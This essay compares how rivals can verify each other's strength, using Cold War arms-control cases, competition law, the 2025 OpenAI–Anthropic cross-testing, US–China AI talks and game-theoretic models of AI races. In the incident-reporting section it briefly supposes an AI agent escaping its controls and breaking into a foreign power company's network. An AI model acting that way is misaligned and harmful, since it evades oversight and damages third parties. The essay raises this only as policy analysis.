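A claim that nobody can check is very weak evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's unreleased model is better than its own, and the rival announces that it is. The rival might say this to impress investors even if its model were worse, so the chance is still about 50%. Now suppose the company can run its own test on the rival's model, and that a better model passes 95% of the time and a worse one 10% of the time. If the rival's model passes, the chance that it is better rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%.

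Silence is also hard to interpret, because both weak and strong rivals may keep quiet. A strong rival may hide its strength so that competitors do not speed up or work out which approach succeeded. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that governments sometimes go to war when both would be better off settling, partly because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would stop publishing the size of its nuclear arsenal, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. He also announced that the arsenal would grow. Without the second announcement, observers could not have told from the new secrecy whether the arsenal was growing or shrinking.

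From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over cutting their forces in Central Europe, but they could not agree on how many troops the Pact had there. In 1976 the Pact declared about 805,000 ground troops, over 150,000 fewer than NATO had counted. NATO did not believe the figure, the two sides never agreed on inspections that could have settled the dispute, and the talks ended without a treaty.

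### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles within a few years. Politicians began to talk about a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

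Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief that his country was ahead in missiles. In 1959 he boasted of a factory that had turned out 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. He had few missiles that could reach the United States, so he gained from a bluff that made Washington more cautious. He had also rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the two countries let each other photograph their territory from the air, which would have exposed the bluff.

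In February 1960 the United States estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy tended to give lower figures than the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large deployment but had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites. That one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had. As more film came in, estimates of Soviet missile launchers fell, and by September 1961 US intelligence agencies put the number at 10 to 25. The Soviet Union seems to have had about four operational launchers, while the United States had dozens.

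The United States had therefore underestimated its own standing, and it corrected the error by spying, without Moscow's cooperation. Kennedy's administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted even more. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric publicly described America's superiority in October 1961, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. Some historians think this contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

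### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT). The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, though both governments said they would respect the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations.

The accusation depended on how analysts converted earthquake readings into yields. An underground explosion shakes the ground, and distant stations record its magnitude. Analysts had calibrated the conversion mainly on American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and carries the waves better. In formulas that seismologists later published, the magnitude $m$ of an explosion of $Y$ kilotons is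 roughly

$$m = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10}Y \;\text{ in Nevada}, \qquad m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y \;\text{ at Semipalatinsk}$$

A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.1. The Nevada formula would give it a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. The American government already allowed for some of the difference, and in 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates by about a fifth. But officials and seismologists still disagreed about how large the allowance should be.

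In 1988 the American and Soviet governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests at the test site. Teams from both countries measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, each planned for between 100 and 150 kilotons. The main American method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the team calculated the yield from the speed at which the cable shortened. The instruments recorded what happened in the rock, and the two sides agreed on safeguards to stop them picking up signals from the weapon itself. Each side could therefore measure the other's yield without learning how the bomb worked.

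The Americans had now measured the yield of a Soviet explosion directly and recorded its magnitude at their distant stations. The result supported the seismologists who thought that Washington had been overestimating the size of Soviet tests. One explosion is weak evidence about a whole test site, and many experts had reached the same view before 1988. The measurement probably mattered most because it gave both governments a yield figure that neither had to take on trust. In 1990 they agreed on a protocol that allowed such measurements for tests above 50 kilotons, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0.

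### Counting warheads

The START treaty of 1991 made exchange routine. The two sides gave each other detailed data on their missiles, bombers and bases, updated it every six months and sent inspectors to check it. START expired in 2009, and New START replaced it in 2011, limiting each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. In ten of them, inspectors could visit a base with deployed weapons, choose a missile and count its warheads. The host could keep the warheads covered to hide their design.

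Random inspections are more likely to detect large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, a single inspection would have had a 10% chance of finding such a missile, and ten inspections in a year would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. If Russia had cheated on only one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10% a year, but cheating on that scale would hardly have changed the nuclear balance.

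The treaty also had a commission for disputes. Russia complained that it could not confirm the United States had disabled 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers, which Washington no longer counted under the treaty. The two sides never fully settled the argument, but unlike the dispute in Vienna, it concerned a known number of known weapons.

By early 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START. In September 2022, in their last full exchange, the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549. But inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. A later State Department report said Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts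 of 2024, a judgment that inspections could have made firmer.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, mention a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same but, according to VietNamNet, says it got no answer. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China. When Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, they agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026).

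Each government can still count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries, because a missile that can carry three looks the same when it carries one. Each government must now estimate that number from other intelligence, as both did before the 1990s, and the estimates could become less accurate as more time passes since the last inspections.

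### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, revived Eisenhower's idea after the Cold War. It let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs. The host country's officials travelled on board and inspected the cameras, which could show objects about 30 centimetres across. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures. The treaty's more than thirty members made over 1,500 flights.

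The United States could learn more from its own satellites, so the treaty mattered most to smaller countries that had none. They could look at Russian forces themselves instead of relying on Washington's account. Washington could use the photographs to convince allies without revealing what its satellites could do.

In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. It accused Russia of breaking the treaty by limiting flights near its border with Georgia and over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Supporters of the treaty accepted that Russia was in breach but thought the flights were worth keeping. The United States left that November, and Russia followed in December 2021, saying that American allies might pass pictures of Russian territory to the United States. The remaining members can still fly over one another, but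 the treaty no longer covers the two countries whose forces worried people most.

### What competitors may tell one another

Competition law restricts what companies, unlike governments, can tell their rivals, because a company that knows its rivals' plans can match their prices instead of undercutting them. In the United States, exchanging information with a competitor is not automatically illegal, and courts consider whether the exchange is likely to harm competition. Exchanges about planned prices and output are the riskiest.

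In 1992 the European Commission banned an information exchange among companies selling tractors in Britain. Every member could see each rival's sales and market share, down to small local areas. The four largest suppliers had about 80% of the market, and the Commission thought that so much detail would discourage them from competing. It objected partly because the exchange gave each company an accurate picture of its relative standing. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998.

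Exchanging information can weaken competition between rivals. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices each concrete company actually charged, hoping to help buyers. Within a year, prices had risen by 15 to 20%. Economists who studied the episode concluded that publishing the prices had helped the companies avoid undercutting one another.

Until 2023, American regulators had guidance describing when an exchange of information was unlikely to cause legal trouble. They wrote it for health care, but other industries followed it too. An independent body had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each published figure, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The regulators withdrew the guidance as out of date, so companies are now less certain which exchanges are safe.

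These conditions would suit AI companies poorly. Few companies compete for first place, and the median lead in Epoch AI's record of past leaders was about ten weeks, so data more than three months old would often show an outdated leader. Still, scores for models already on sale are probably much safer to exchange than prices or release dates. An agreement to delay releases together would go beyond exchanging information and would face much stricter rules.

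Competitors have also learned about their standing through benchmarking, in which a neutral body collects comparable data from each company. *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, reported a study of about 90 car assembly plants around the world. The car makers cooperated partly because the researchers promised not to identify most of the plants. After adjusting for differences in the cars and in the work each plant did, the researchers found that Japanese plants took an average of 16.8 hours to assemble a car, compared with 25.1 for American-owned plants in North America and 36.2 for European plants. The Japanese plants also had fewer defects. A manager who had blamed the Japanese lead on cheap labour now had to explain why Japanese plants needed fewer hours.

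Learning how one compares with others does not guarantee improvement. American hospitals can join a programme that compares their surgical results with those of other members. In 2015 Nicholas Osborne and colleagues compared 263 participating hospitals with 526 similar ones that had not joined. Results improved in both groups, but no faster in the participating hospitals. Those hospitals may have corrected their beliefs about their performance without learning how to improve it.

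### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

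Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Its own o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more mistakes. These are rare cases of AI companies publishing results unfavourable to themselves alongside a rival's.

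The exercise did little to settle which company was ahead, because it evaluated safety rather than ability. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before the results appeared. Each company also knew its own models better than its rival's, so it may have drawn weaker performance from the rival's models.

Commercial rivalry soon limited the cooperation. Wired reported in early August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A rival can therefore compare released models even when relations are bad.

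Several AI companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. A company might learn through this exchange that a rival's model has become good at designing dangerous viruses. But the agreement is meant to help members manage risks and does not commit them to report how their best models compare.

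### The US-China AI dialogue

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that month that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although officials from both had already met in Geneva in May 2024.

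On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Such an exchange would have covered how each country tests its models, but not necessarily how well the models performed.

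Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump announced afterwards that the two would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU reported that he gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

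It is doubtful that the promised meeting of the dialogue took place. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI*, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen on AI. No public account mentions a comparison of the two countries' AI capabilities, though officials could have discussed this privately.

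American officials therefore still judge China's position from the outside. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said after returning from Shenzhen that he thought Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind". He may be right about chips, but the US could lead by many years in chips and by only months in models. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If so, the talks began because of a belief about relative standing that they have not yet tested.

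### What could rivals share safely?

AI developers guard their training methods and the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. They would lose less by sharing other facts.

| Fact | What each side would declare | How the other side could check it | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | The best model's score on an agreed test | A neutral evaluator runs the test on both models | How strong an unreleased model is |
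| Computing power | How many AI chips of each type it controls, and where | Satellite images, electricity use and visits to some sites | Spending plans and possible targets |
| Incidents | What an AI system did, when, and whom it affected | The records of the people affected | Weak points in security |

Test results are the most direct evidence of which company is ahead. Neither company would want to share its scores first, since the other could then keep its own secret. Both could send their scores to a neutral body that would release them together or not at all. The harder problem is that a company can submit a model weaker than its best, much as the Soviet Union chose which bomb the Americans measured in 1988.

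The Joint Verification Experiment still suggests a use for a single shared test. Suppose American evaluators judge a Chinese model to be eight months behind, but the gap falls to six months when its developer helps them run it with the best settings and tools. The evaluators then know that their usual method underrated this model by two months, and can make a similar allowance for the developer's later models. They would need to repeat the exercise from time to time, because AI changes quickly, unlike the geology of the test site in Kazakhstan.

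Computing power is easier to check because large data centres are hard to hide. A modern AI chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts can run roughly 70,000 of them. The two sides would have to agree on exactly what to count. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that Chinese developers lack advanced chips and memory. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which Washington moved to restrict in November 2026, so a count of the chips inside China would miss some of what they use.

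The two governments have already chosen AI incidents as the subject for exchanging information. Incident reports could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said in December that the two countries should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report, according to Free Press Journal. The reports could also contain evidence of capability, since an agent that escapes its controls and breaks into a well-defended network shows some of what it can do. But a government that reported such incidents honestly would look more dangerous, and perhaps more advanced, than one that kept quiet. A low count from one side could therefore mean that its systems are safer, that they are weaker, or that it is reporting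 less candidly.

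## Whether accurate beliefs make a race safer

Incident reports, red teams and outside tests can each bring a leader's belief about a rival closer to the truth. Game theorists have found that accurate beliefs make rivals less reckless in some races but not in others, depending largely on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth.

### When the truth prevents a race

Suppose two rival companies can split the gains from advanced AI equally or race for all of them. If either refuses to split, both must race, and the winner takes everything. Each company values its gains at the square root of its share, so the first half matters more to it than the second. An equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.707, to each. Winning everything is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so a race with a chance $p$ of winning is worth

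$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

A company should therefore race only if its chance of winning is above 70.7%.

| True chance of winning | Chance the company believes it has | Choice based on the belief | Choice based on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | Race | Split |
| 90% | 95% | Race | Race |
| 75% | 60% | Split | Race |

The company with a true chance of 50% races by mistake, giving up 0.707 for a race worth only 0.5 to it. Learning the truth would stop it. The company with a 90% chance races whether or not anyone corrects it. Correcting overplacement therefore does most good when the sides are close, because only a mistaken belief would then lead a company to race. Accurate beliefs can also start a race, as they do when the company that underrates itself learns the truth.

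Leaders usually think about their lead in months, not their chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, connects the two with the formula

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the leader's advantage and $\sigma$ is how uncertain the technology is. If $\sigma$ is six months, a six-month lead gives a 73% chance of winning and a four-month lead gives 66%. A company that believes it is six months ahead when it is four months ahead would therefore race by mistake. If $\sigma$ is really twelve months, even a true six-month lead gives only 62%. A company can measure its lead correctly and still race by mistake because it is too sure of what the lead is worth.

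The companies could also agree to an unequal split. A company with a 90% chance of winning would accept any share above 81%, since √0.81 = 0.9, and a rival with a 10% chance would accept anything above 1%. If the stronger company took 85%, both would prefer the deal to racing. But if each believes it has a 75% chance, each wants more than 56%, and no deal can satisfy both.

The idea that accurate beliefs make a race safer is a version of an old theory that wars are more likely when two countries disagree about their relative power. Critics called the theory incoherent, because a rational leader should treat a rival's willingness to fight as evidence of the rival's strength. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that standard models of bargaining already explain how optimism leads to war. For example, a side that thinks it is strong offers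 its opponent less and accepts a higher risk of refusal.

Racing is also dangerous in itself. If it carried a 10% chance of a disaster that left both companies with nothing, the threshold would rise to 0.707 / 0.9, or about 79%, and a company that believed it had a 75% chance would accept the split. It can only do so if the split is available. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when each side expects the other to go ahead anyway, both face the same disaster whoever acts, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision.

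### The danger of learning that the race is close

Companies in a race also choose how much safety to give up, and accurate beliefs can make that choice more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this choice. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

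A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ is the level of enmity. At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of safety levels where no team could do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses

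$$s = \frac{x}{1+e} = \frac{x}{2}$$

A strong team expects to win anyway and can afford to be careful, while a weak one gambles.

If both teams know both capabilities, the gap $\Delta$ between them decides the leader's safety. To match the leader's score, the rival would have to cut its own safety to $s - \Delta$, and its AI would then work with that probability. If it stays behind, it gets $(1-e)s$. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as $s - \Delta \le (1-e)s$, so the leader can afford safety of up to

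$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

and no higher than 1.

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5. If it knows only that, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25% whatever the rival's capability. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.3, the gap is 1.2, so it can be fully safe and the risk falls to zero. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.2, the gap is 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

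Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. A leader that discovers its rival is very far behind can at most become fully safe, but one that discovers its rival is level can abandon nearly every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result by saying that more information increases the danger, but their formulas show exceptions:

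| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capability can vary a great deal, secrecy is much safer than teams knowing each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. This happens less often than two teams being close in capability, which is when they would take risks if they knew each other's capability. When capability varies little and enmity is moderate, secrecy is more dangerous, because most teams consider themselves weak enough to take risks.

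Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but it is no longer a realistic choice for AI companies. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant because nobody knew which route would lead to powerful AI. Companies now measure their own models constantly. Whether they should also know their rivals' results is still an open question.

### How much a small lead matters

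In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this for two competing states. If their performance levels after paying for safety are $k_i$ and $k_j$, the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

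In this formula, $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if $m$ is 1, 65% if $m$ is 6 and 99% if $m$ is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race in which states know no one's capability is never riskier than one in which each state knows only its own. Compared with the latter, making both capabilities public lowers the risk when decisiveness is low but can raise it when decisiveness is high. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, the effect reverses at $m = 6$. Below that, a state gains little by cutting safety even against a close rival, so the benefit of discovering that some rivals are far behind outweighs the harm of discovering that others are close. Above it, a state that finds itself level with its rival has a strong reason to give up safety.

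Public information may do little harm above the switch. At the same settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% with either kind of information when the better performer always wins. In that extreme case, public information is clearly worse if capabilities are spread more widely (10% against 1% in the table).

Emery-Xu and colleagues say decisiveness is hard to measure and do not estimate it for AI. They expect it to be low when nobody knows how to build a technology and high when the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist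 Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere.

If AI follows that pattern, publishing comparisons between companies could be safe early in the race and dangerous near the end. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasted about seven weeks, so small leads on public tests have decided little so far. Winning a race to a single breakthrough that rivals could not copy would be far more decisive.

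### Rivals who overrate themselves

In both models, teams are uncertain about capability but not overconfident. A team that knows only its own capability makes no systematic error about its rival's, because it knows how likely each possible capability is. Publishing the scores therefore removes uncertainty without correcting any bias, so the models provide little evidence about what happens when a red team or an outside evaluator persuades a company that it has been overrating itself.

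A model of how inflated judgments affect safety would need to distinguish the capability each team believes it has from its true capability. Beliefs would determine how much safety each team chose, and true capabilities would determine who won. The model would also have to specify whether each team knows that the other is biased.

Correcting teams' overestimates of their own capabilities could make a race more dangerous, according to a rough calculation with Armstrong and colleagues' formula. In this calculation, two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$ know only their own capabilities, and each overestimates its own by 0.3 without suspecting that the other does the same. A team with capability 1.5 thinks it has 1.8, so it chooses safety of 0.9 instead of 0.75. The average risk of disaster is then 20%, compared with 33% for unbiased teams. Correcting one team raises the risk to about 30%, but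 that team would then win about 63% of its races against the uncorrected one, so each team gains by correcting itself.

The answer would differ if the teams overrated the safety of their systems instead of their capability. A team that thinks its AI has a 90% chance of working when the true chance is 75% may launch it too soon, so correcting that belief could lower the risk.

Economists have studied biased players in Tullock contests, in which a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024), an overconfident player overestimates how much its effort counts. With two evenly matched players, more overconfidence in either one lowers the effort of both. In the 2025 version, moderate overconfidence raises effort when there are more than two players, and overconfidence always draws more players into the contest.

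Suppose players compete for a $100 prize by spending money. Two players with accurate beliefs would each spend $25, but if each thinks its own dollars count double, each spends about $22. With five players, the same mistake raises spending from $16 each to about $22, or $111 in total, which is more than the prize is worth. Correcting the mistake would therefore increase spending between two players and reduce it among five. If the same reasoning applied to AI, accurate beliefs might do more good among several American companies than between Washington and Beijing. But these contests leave out the possibility of disaster, and putting in more effort is not the same as cutting safety.

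They do share one result with the square-root example, which is that overconfidence brings in rivals who would otherwise have stayed out. Correcting overconfidence is therefore more likely to help before the companies commit to a race than after it has started.

There is also evidence that overconfidence may benefit the side that has it. *Fortune Favours the Bold* reports a computer simulation of wars between states in which overconfident states came to outnumber unbiased and underconfident ones. A state that fights more often can profit from risky opportunities that a more realistic one would decline. If a technology race rewarded boldness in the same way, a government that corrected its overconfidence could lose ground to a rival that did not.

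### What a side does when it learns it is behind

Correcting a supposed leader's inflated view of itself may show it that it isn't ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme little urgency until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed that the Soviets were ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite. It failed in December and succeeded in January.

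By contrast, most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. Some, such as Argentina and Brazil, have the technical ability to build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this restraint to a large gap that everyone knows about, though treaties and the threat of sanctions also discourage nuclear weapons programmes.

Being wrong about a rival can also cause a rush, as it did when Americans believed in the missile gap. Albert Einstein later said he would not have helped bring about the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet accurate beliefs might not have prevented the rush in either case. The United States kept adding missiles after its satellites had disproved the gap, and the Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. These examples illustrate the model but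 do not test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to show its different outcomes.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some direct evidence of how people react to their position in a race. The experiment paired 338 people in a game in which a safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they added to the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Each pair faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

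Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People played unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. If both players had just played safe, each step ahead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter.

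The effect of position was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe move, who if anything took more risks when they were ahead. The clearest finding is that people copy a rival's recklessness. The experiment did not vary what players knew about each other, so it cannot show how someone who wrongly thinks she is ahead would react to learning the truth.

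A laggard that speeds up adds danger only if it can cause a disaster itself or push the leader into one. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, whatever the states know, risk rises as the eventual loser's precautions have more effect on safety. They also report that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in the work that became *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a larger gap between competitors raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. An evaluator who tells a company that it is a year behind may calm it if it can accept the rival's success, but provoke it if it cannot.

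### When rivals can respond to each other

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, each side chooses its level of safety once. Real companies can watch a rival and change course, so a company that promises to slow down can also use information to show that it is doing so.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed, and both firms risk losing everything once the more advanced model gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a pace below their top speed. If it is high, they can keep to the speed of safety research. If it is in between, they can do so only if each would soon notice the other speeding up.

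A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the slower pace gains a lead of

$$L(1-g)$$

where $L$ is how long its models stay hidden. If safety research moves at half the top speed and models stay secret for six months, the cheat gains three months before anyone reacts. Outside evaluators who saw unreleased models could shorten that delay, which is a reason to want the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. In this model a firm that is behind always races to catch up, but this does no harm as long as it stays behind, because the risk depends only on the most advanced model.

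Faster information does not always help, however. An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that a firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If it is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. At intermediate trust, moderately faster monitoring can make matters worse, because each firm then prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Much faster monitoring makes stopping first safe again.

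Both papers assume that the firms know how likely a disaster is, and neither tests its results on real companies. In both, the outcome also depends on whether a firm believes its rival would stop if the firm did. An evaluator can use capability tests to tell a company that its rival is two months behind, but not whether the rival would stop too.
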